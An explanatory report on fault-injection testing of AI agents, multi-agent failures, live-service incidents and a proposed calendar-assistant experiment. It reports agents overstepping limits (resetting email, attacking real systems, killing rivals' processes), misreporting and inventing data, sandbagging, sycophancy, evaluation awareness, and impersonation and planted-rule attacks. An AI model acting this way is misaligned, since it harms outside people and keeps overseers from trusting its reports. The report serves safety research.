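After a failed tool call, an agent should sometimes retry, sometimes correct the request, and sometimes stop and tell the user. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested how models make this decision in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, giving 13 open models the same errors in different parts of the conversation.

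The first study compared four ways of presenting an error and used a rule fixed in advance to choose the best. The winning method deleted the failed call from the conversation and added a note to the user's earlier request. The note described the error and gave one sentence of advice, for example that retrying would not help and the model should tell the user. Most models did better with this method, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse because it kept calling tools after errors it could not fix.

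Stronger wording made no difference. Told not to call any tool again, the model stopped in none of 60 cases. When the researchers put the instruction in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59. They then repeated the comparison with larger models. Llama-3.3-70B reacted to errors it could not fix as follows:

| How the model learned of the error | Stopped as it should |
|---|---|
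| Error left in the tool's message, with no advice | 95% |
| Failed call deleted, note added to the earlier request | 2% |
| Failed call kept, same note in a new user message | 100% |

This is a clear case of an unforeseen interaction. The model normally stops, the advice is correct, and deleting failed calls to tidy a conversation seems harmless, but together they produce an agent that does not stop. Without the two Llama models, the two ways of delivering the note differed by no more than 0.2 points on average, so a team that tested only other models would probably have missed the problem.

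In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access. Without an added note, the agent invented the data and wrote a results file anyway in a third of runs with Qwen3-8B and half with Qwen3-32B. When a new user message included the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. The exact rates mean little because there were only six tasks, but a simple measure of completed work would count harmful output like the invented file as a success.

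The remedy could itself cause problems, because the note's advice for temporary errors is to repeat the call. If the call was a payment that had gone through before the connection failed, a runtime like Xu's simple versions would pay twice. Woo and colleagues warn about this and recommend such advice only when repeating the call is safe. Their controlled tests could not have revealed the problem because they used tools that only read data.

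### Noise inside the model

Experimenters can also inject a fault into the model itself. A model may hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice, Kreer and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it may raise the score of a sandbagging model by disrupting the sandbagging before it destroys the ability being tested.

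Unlike in most fault injection, the warning sign in this method is an improvement. The method depends on faults disrupting the withholding more easily than the ability itself, which may not be true of every model. In a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform and another try to identify them, and the second team could not do so reliably. Training on a correct demonstration consistently restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too.

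### Robustness scores and discoveries

Most figures from these experiments are robustness scores, which measure how far performance falls when a fault from a predefined list occurs in a task with a known right answer. These scores help developers choose between designs, but it was already clear that agents would do worse with broken tools. All failures also count the same, so an agent that apologises and stops may get the same score as one that changes the wrong customer's record.

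Known answers matter even more for detecting silent failures. Zhou and colleagues could count these failures because they had defined the evidence each task required, and Iannillo could because the task had a known answer (150 euros at an exchange rate of 1.1 is 165 dollars). A company that runs an agent for the public seldom has such an answer key, so it could inject the same faults and not notice the failures.

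Few of the experiments look for interactions between faults. AgentChaos includes combined faults, which lowered MapCoder's success rate by up to 86 percentage points, but a larger drop than single faults cause is not enough to show an interaction. If one fault makes 30 percent of tasks fail and another makes 40 percent fail, the two together should make 58 percent fail even if neither affects the other. Researchers would have to test each fault alone and then both together, and look for a failure rate well above the one expected from independent faults. The experiments also start from a chosen fault, whereas groups of agents sometimes misbehave when nothing has broken.

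Woo and colleagues wrote down their predictions and the thresholds for success before collecting data. One prediction, that their chosen method would not add many useless tool calls, was wrong, and they found the Llama problem while looking for the reason. If other teams also recorded what they expected from each fault, readers could count how often the results surprised the researchers.

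## Unforeseen behaviour in agent groups and live AI services

AI agents can also cause harm when no one has introduced a fault. Researchers have looked for such failures by letting people interact freely with a group of agents, and by comparing a team of agents with a single agent on the same job. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained how changes to their live services unexpectedly made answers worse.

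### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, unrestricted use of a command shell and memory files that it could rewrite. Each also had an owner who had set it up, but other people could write to it by email or on the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers looked for weaknesses in the agents, using both ordinary requests and attacks.

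In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept asking and twice approved a more drastic solution, so Ash reset its whole email setup. This cut off its access to email, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the original message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset command and the mail provider had both worked normally.

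The failures differed in how much hostility they required:

| What happened | Did it need an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Ash disabled its own email to protect a secret | No, only persistent requests |
| Ash started two monitoring scripts that would never stop | No, only a request to watch a file |
| Two agents answered each other for at least nine days | No, only an instruction to keep replying |
| The Kimi service cut off answers about Hong Kong politics with an "unknown error" | No |
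| Ash published six researchers' names without their consent | No |
| Agents ran file commands for people who did not own them | Only a stranger who asked |
| Ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server | Someone had to send them, though this could happen by accident |
| An agent revealed bank details and a social security number | Yes, someone with a false pretext |
| Ash agreed to leave its own server | Yes, someone who exploited its apologies |
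| Ash wiped its memory files | Yes, someone posing as the owner |
| Ash tried to get other agents to shut down | Yes, someone who planted false rules |
| Ash sent a false accusation to its email contacts | Yes, someone posing as the owner |

A researcher first impersonated the owner by taking their display name in a channel where Ash already knew the account. Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name. Testing only the first channel would have missed this failure.

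A researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules and, without being asked, shared them with another agent by sending it the link.

Shapira and colleagues also recorded safe behaviour. An agent refused to follow or pass on hidden instructions, including more than 14 versions that used false signs of authority. Agents also refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages. In another case, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Without being told to, the two agents later shared summaries of their work. Doug warned that the researcher was probing both of them, and they agreed to be more cautious.

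These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions, so the trial is probably weak evidence of what such agents would do if left alone for months.

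### Why a team may be less careful than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents that used the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

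Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. The budget would cover treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the cases. Catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget, and the researchers measured whether a team chose differently from a single agent.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

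A second task was to recommend news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted the result of one task from the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, or to try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average advantage of single agents fell from 24.1 points to 3.9.

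This is good evidence but not proof of the cause. The researchers assigned the team structures at random, but not the three behaviours. They used another Claude model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts, and told it beforehand how well each program had performed, which could have biased its findings. The model had to support each finding with a quotation, which limits the bias but may not remove it. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16 percent of the gap, and that result could be due to chance.

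The table shows how much several changes improved the safety score of an ordinary team, averaged over the models:

| Change | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Make one coder responsible for overall safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Add both the safety lead and the document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |

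Combining the lead with the group chat was the most reliable option. The lead alone made almost no difference in the news task, and the group chat's effect in the sepsis task could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A company that added reviewers as a safeguard could therefore still have most of the problem.

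### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent a different user and made the users share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to add their code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. They usually ran each scenario 20 times for each arrangement. In the comparison below, the separate agents could message one another, and the scores are percentages of the best possible result:

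| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

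The settings failed for different reasons. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents acted more aggressively, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a company that measured only the total value of completed work would have counted it as an improvement.

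The food orders and bookings failed partly because of a race condition. In at least 94 percent of runs, the special request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these runs then succeeded, but 46 percent succeeded by chance when repeated with no change, so the block accounts for only the 27-point difference. When only a lead agent could place the order, just 47 percent succeeded, although adding a lead had helped greatly with the computing budget.

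Messaging did not always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another did better than those that could, 81 percent against 70 on the runs available for both, though the agents without messaging could still share information through patients' notes. When the facts came in over several calls and Opus 5 agents failed to book a patient, at least one agent usually had all the relevant facts by the end. Stricter booking instructions raised the team's overall success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84. Much of the clinic's problem therefore came from missing rules rather than the number of agents.

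One clinic failure came from a software safeguard that retired any agent after five empty replies in a row. With GPT-5.6-terra, this happened in nearly every run in which agents could not message one another. In 36 runs, calls to retired agents went unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time.

The results depend on the researchers' scenarios, which they wrote with help from language models and designed so that users' needs would conflict. Comparing against a single agent that sees everyone's requests also sets a demanding standard, because people who share a clinic or a computing budget may not want to share an agent.

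Agents built on the same model can also make the same bad choice at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to submit jobs through a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests while the system accepted 117 jobs. This resembles a retry storm, but it needed no initial fault. In another experiment, three agents received conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Many agents disabled one another's accounts or wrote software that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement.

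### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes in an update. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update changed the use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main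 reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A simplified example shows how harmless changes could combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' reactions score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. If the main signal started with all the weight, two changes that each took 20 points from it could therefore pass separate tests but together make the model favour flattering answers.

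OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company could have tested it by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes it named, and comparing how much each version flattered users. OpenAI mentions no such experiment in its account, so one change may have caused most of the flattery.

Before the release, the new model had generally done well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared questions. A small number of users tried it in a live trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for the model discouraged it, as a former OpenAI safety researcher pointed out to Fortune (2025). The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the model.

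Staff noticed the problem by watching early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger live trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, which was also part of what the update had trained the model on, so adding users would only have made that measurement more precise. OpenAI instead needed test conversations in which a user was mistaken or about to do something rash, with a count of how often each version agreed. A longer trial might have helped if it had followed what happened to users over time. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

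### Three bugs at once

Anthropic's case began with ordinary bugs, but their overlap made them hard to diagnose. In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company could not easily distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began an investigation in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs:

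- **Routing:** From 5 August, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts.
- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally choose unsuitable words or characters. Notes on the company's account, also called *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, mention Thai and Chinese characters in English answers.
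- **Compiler:** A code change exposed a hidden bug in the software that translates the model's calculations for a type of Google chip. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

The clearest interaction occurred when a change in how engineers spread traffic among servers made the routing bug more common. The bug at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers made the change on 29 August, and two days later the bug affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour. An unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, adds that a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

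The three bugs also made one another harder to diagnose. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Engineers looking for one fault behind all the complaints would have found evidence against every candidate. Anthropic was still learning how far the problem extended on 12 September, when its *Model output quality* (2025) recorded that one of the issues also affected Opus 3.

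Anthropic could have noticed the routing bug sooner by testing each group of servers separately. Suppose a correctly configured server answers 90 percent of a set of test questions correctly and a wrongly configured one answers 60 percent. If 0.8 percent of questions go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by only 0.24 points. Engineers would need about 250,000 questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only 32 questions for each. Engineers could have detected the corrupted output by counting characters from unexpected alphabets in English answers.

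Similar problems occurred between March and April 2026, when three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, affected different users at different times. One was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later step, which made Claude seem forgetful (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Another told Claude to write less and, combined with other changes to its instructions, made its code worse. Anthropic reports that at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. To trigger the idle-session bug, a tester would have had to leave a session alone for over an hour and then continue it, which few automated tests do.

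### Could an experiment have come first?

For most of these problems, someone could have designed an experiment that exposed them before users did:

| Problem | Experiment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's email reset | Ask an agent to do something its tools do not allow | Checking the real mailbox and not the agent's report |
| Teams that missed sepsis cases | Give a team and a single agent the same job | Choosing a measure of harm |
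| Orders placed before messages arrived | Delay messages between agents | Knowing what each user had asked for |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Test the combined update with mistaken users | Deciding to measure sycophancy |
| Misrouted Claude requests | Send the same questions to each group of servers | Repeating the test after every change |

Only the delayed messages need a standard chaos experiment. The other cases involve no missing server or broken connection to imitate, so they need an unusual request, a comparison or a better measure. The routing test is the easiest to automate because engineers only have to expect servers running the same model to perform equally well, without suspecting a particular bug.

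An open-ended trial is more useful when nobody knows what to measure. The researchers who worked with Ash invented approaches, such as the false holidays, that were unlikely to appear on a list of faults. But such a trial cannot show whether a failure affects one conversation in ten or one in a million. Controlled studies can estimate that rate for the tasks they include and show whether a change to the team made a difference, but with only 20 or 30 runs of each arrangement, they can easily miss rare failures. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose two programming tasks on which earlier researchers had found a gap, so their results do not show how common such gaps are.

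Incident reports show which problems escaped a company's tests and reached its customers. Outsiders can seldom check the explanations, because only the company can rerun the old version with one change removed. As with other outage reports, the company also chooses which incidents to explain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many similar problems its tests caught in time.

A well-designed test can become outdated if people start using a service differently. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Test conversations that represented ChatGPT's users in early 2024 would have understated the danger of flattery in April 2025.

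## Whether live experiments could work for deployed AI

The fault-injection studies of AI agents described earlier used prepared tasks, so no customer depended on the answers. A live experiment would cause the same kinds of fault while an agent worked for real users. Engineers can do this to an online service because six conditions more or less hold there:

1. They can measure the steady state.
2. They can limit the blast radius.
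3. They can undo the effects.
4. They have a realistic fault model.
5. They can repeat the experiment and get a similar result.
6. The system does not change its behaviour because it notices the test.

### The case for trying it

Much of the tooling for live experiments already exists. Companies can give a new model to a few users first, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and they could give some users a faulty tool in the same way. *AgentCheck* sits between an agent and its tools and changes a tool's response before the agent receives it. The injector that Iannillo and colleagues built also works from outside, so developers do not have to modify the agent.

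Real use also produces combinations that testers leave out, such as the long idle sessions that triggered the Claude Code bug. Waiting for faults to occur naturally is still a poor substitute for causing them. Zhou and colleagues point out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends fault injection for agents. It covers broken tools, failures of coordination (such as lost messages or agents that wait for one another forever) and disruptions to a business process, such as a late approval. It advises companies to rerun the tests whenever an agent's behaviour changes, block a release that handles failures worse than before, and add cases from real incidents. But it proposes running the tests in a shared staging environment or a dedicated "chaos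 environment", not on customers. Gupta likewise tests agents under conditions that imitate production. Neither source argues for experiments on live users, so the argument for them depends on how well the six conditions hold.

### Measuring normal behaviour

Netflix can use stream starts to judge whether its service is working because a viewer who presses play wants a film to start. An AI service has similar measures, such as completed tasks, tool errors and users' ratings, but all of them can look normal while the answers are wrong, as happened with early users' reactions to GPT-4o. AWS describes business-process disruptions as cases where "the system looks healthy to monitoring but delivers wrong or incomplete outcomes".

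An assistant's work can be measured well when someone soon learns whether it was right, such as whether a program passes its tests or a meeting clashes with another. Advice about an illness or a divorce is much harder to judge. A company could randomly divide users into two groups and compare how they fared a year later, but it would have to follow their private lives, and one bad answer would have a small effect compared with everything else that happened to them. The first condition therefore holds for only some of an assistant's tasks.

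### Containing the harm and undoing it

A film that fails to start seldom harms anyone but the viewer, so limiting the number of users in an experiment also limits the harm. This is less effective for an agent that can send email or publish text, because a single run can reach people who have never used the service.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting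 harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs.

AISI had isolated the agents' test machines from its own systems but had allowed them internet access, which let the agents reach other people's systems without breaking out of the machines. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

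AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. Some effects are impossible to undo. Anthropic mentions a deployed agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library, who had rejected its code. Someone can delete such a post, but by then people will have read it.

An automatic stop also requires quick detection. Netflix's platform stopped two harmful experiments within about three minutes. In AISI's test, the unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems through a connection that should have been closed. One took place in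 January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant set.

Fault injection could itself provoke this behaviour, because an agent may improvise when a tool breaks, whereas a server that loses its database can do only what its programmers wrote. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to exceed their instructions. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An experimenter who breaks a tool may put an agent in the same position on purpose. The lack of a permitted solution cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

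Both organisations have since tightened their rules. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check that each task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds and end any run that crosses the boundary. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A public service whose agent has broad powers cannot meet that standard, but one whose agent can only write drafts for a user to approve comes close.

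### Faults and repetition

Engineers know that servers crash and networks slow down, and they can reproduce both in experiments. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a mix of faults like the one Iannillo and colleagues drew from public problem reports. They advise using this mix to stress-test agents, not to certify them, because it reflects which problems people choose to report.

Many of the failures in the previous section, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Ash's email reset, involved no broken part. Testers can look for such failures from their own accounts, without involving customers. Live fault injection is therefore useful mainly for finding failures in which an ordinary tool or message fault combines with some condition of real use.

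Results from a deployed model are in one respect harder to repeat than results from Netflix's live system, because the model may answer the same request differently each time and nobody can restore the state of the web or of a user's other work. But researchers can save everything the model had received up to the moment of the fault, then run the next step hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. Netflix's engineers cannot rewind their live system this way. Anthropic is using this replay technique to investigate its own incidents.

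The repetitions must also be independent. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The 43 runs with Mythos 5 are therefore weaker evidence of how often it misbehaves than 43 independent runs would be.

### When the model notices the test

A server handles an injected error the same way it handles a natural one, but a language model may recognise signs of a test and act on them. In December 2026 AISI published results showing that a model often considers the possibility that it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

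The model was in an evaluation, and it may have suspected this without acting on the suspicion. To interpret the figure, researchers would need to know how often the model suspects it is being evaluated in ordinary use. If the suspicion is nearly as common there, the model may behave much the same in both settings. If it is rare, a good test result may not apply to real users.

Anthropic has looked for signs that a model's suspicion of being tested affects what it does. Its reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, according to cheema's (2026) LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

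A model may be more careful than usual if it expects inspection, but less careful if it thinks the people affected aren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

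XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. If the models behaved better because they recognised the test, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

Live experiments have an advantage on this point, because the users and their tasks are real. Laboratory environments contain many clues that a test is under way. In April 2026 AISI reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite precautions. In a live experiment only the fault is artificial, and if it closely copies a natural one, the model has little to notice. Experimenters would still have to hide their own labels. Iannillo and colleagues' tool adds a header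 to each response it has altered, which could reveal the test if the model saw it. The label would be safer in the log of the run, where *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* records injected faults.

This advantage does not extend to the worst hazards, because live experiments are easiest to justify when the possible harm is small. To find out whether an agent would help a stranger make a weapon after a safeguard failed, someone would have to disable that safeguard on a public service. Researchers have to study these hazards in closed environments, where test awareness causes the most trouble.

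### A small experiment with a calendar assistant

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads employees' calendars and drafts proposals for meeting times. The assistant cannot send messages or change a calendar. The company wants to know what happens when a calendar lookup returns an incomplete list, a fault that agents may not notice. It could run the following experiment with employees who have agreed to take part:

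1. **Groups:** A program randomly assigns each person to a fault group or a control group. It does not assign individual tasks, because a false list could stay in the assistant's memory and affect the same person's later tasks.
2. **Fault:** In the fault group, the first lookup in each task returns a list that has lost its end. For example, the heading gives 12 appointments but the list shows nine. A second lookup returns the full list, so a careful assistant can still complete the task.
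3. **Main measure:** A silent error is a draft that clashes with a real appointment and carries no warning that the list may be incomplete. The injection software keeps the full list, which gives the company the answer key that live services usually lack.
4. **Correction:** As soon as the software has recorded the draft, it shows the user the full list and marks any clash.
5. **Other harms:** The company records attempts to do anything outside the assistant's permissions, effects on people outside the study, time that users lose, and errors during the following week that might come from a false list in memory. Afterwards it deletes any such list.
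6. **Surprises:** Before the start, the team writes down what it expects. Reviewers who do not know which group a conversation came from then read a random sample and look for problems that nobody listed.

The number of tasks depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let *p*₁ be the share of control tasks with a silent error and *p*₂ the share in the fault group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about

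*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the normal rate is 2 percent and the company wants to detect a rise to 5 percent, *n* is 585. This assumes every task comes from a different person. If each person does five tasks, and tasks by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, *n* must be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. Each group then needs about 820 tasks, or 164 people. Detecting a rise to only 3 percent would take about 1,070 people in each group, with five tasks each.

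The experiment also needs rules for stopping early. The company could begin with one task from each of 50 people in the fault group and stop if eight or more drafts contain silent errors. It would stop unnecessarily about once in 300 times if the true error rate were 5 percent, and would stop 81 percent of the time if the rate were 20 percent. After that stage, the team should make the main comparison only once, at the end. If it checked four times and stopped at the first significant difference, a harmless fault would appear to have an effect about 13 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

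Any attempt to exceed the assistant's permissions should pause the whole experiment. A program outside the assistant should block the action before it happens, as Anthropic's new monitor does in the company's own security tests. The block should not depend on reading the model's reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening. Withholding a tool for sending messages is safer than relying on a monitor to guess what the assistant intends to send.

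The 820 tasks in the fault group could also reveal an interaction that nobody predicted. Suppose the shortened list causes a serious problem only when the user has also just changed time zones. If one task in 100 comes from such a user, the experiment will almost certainly include at least one such task. At one in 1,000 the chance is 56 percent, and at one in 10,000 it is 8 percent. Somebody still has to recognise the problem, and a review of a random sample could easily miss a single case.

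The company can also check whether the injected fault was realistic. If calendar lookups sometimes lose part of a list on their own, it can find those cases in its logs and compare their rate of silent errors with the rate in the experiment. Similar rates would suggest that the assistant did not treat the experiment as a test. Very different rates would suggest that it detected the test or that the injected fault was unrealistic.

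### What a safety case could claim

AISI defines a safety case for AI as an argument for safety only "within a particular training or deployment context". The calendar experiment could support such a safety claim if the claim specified the fault and the conditions.

Suppose the company finds 16 silent errors in the control group's 820 tasks and 21 in the fault group's. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. After allowing for repeated tasks by the same people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 2.3. The company cannot claim that the fault has no effect, but it can put a rough upper limit on the effect:

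| Claim | Would this result support it? |
|---|---|
| One shortened list per task adds no more than about 2.3 silent errors per 100 tasks | Yes, for this version of the assistant and similar users |
| The external block stops unauthorised actions | Only if the assistant attempted some, or staff tested the block separately |
| The assistant copes with faulty tools | No, because the company tested one fault in one tool |
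| The assistant would be safe if it could send invitations | No, because its mistakes could then reach other people |
| The company has found all the hazards | No |

More experiments would not establish the last claim, because they cannot show that a list of hazards is complete. Even if no serious harm occurred in the fault group, the rate of serious harm could still be about one in 270 tasks by the 3/*n* rule, or higher because the tasks are not independent. The first claim would also need a new test whenever the company changed the model, its instructions or its tools.

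Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. A model that attacks someone after persuading itself that the person is not real could do the same in ordinary use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

### Consent and who should run the tests

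A company has good reason to ask users before running this experiment and to correct each error quickly, because users may have no way to see that an answer is wrong, unlike viewers whose film has not started. The company could argue that it does not need special consent, since its tools already fail from time to time and it changes its models without asking each user, but in this experiment it knowingly lets the assistant pass on false information.

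Participants need to know what kind of fault to expect, what harm it could do and how to leave, but not when it will happen. People who expect faults will check the assistant's work more carefully, which biases any measure of what they do with a draft, so the main measure should be the draft itself. Volunteers may also give the assistant different tasks than other users do, and changing the measure does not remove that bias. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so someone other than their manager should ask them, and the manager should not learn who declined.

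A live experiment may affect people who have not agreed to take part, such as the software maintainer in AISI's test. Nobody can get consent in advance from everyone an agent might contact, so a live experiment should use only agents that cannot reach outsiders.

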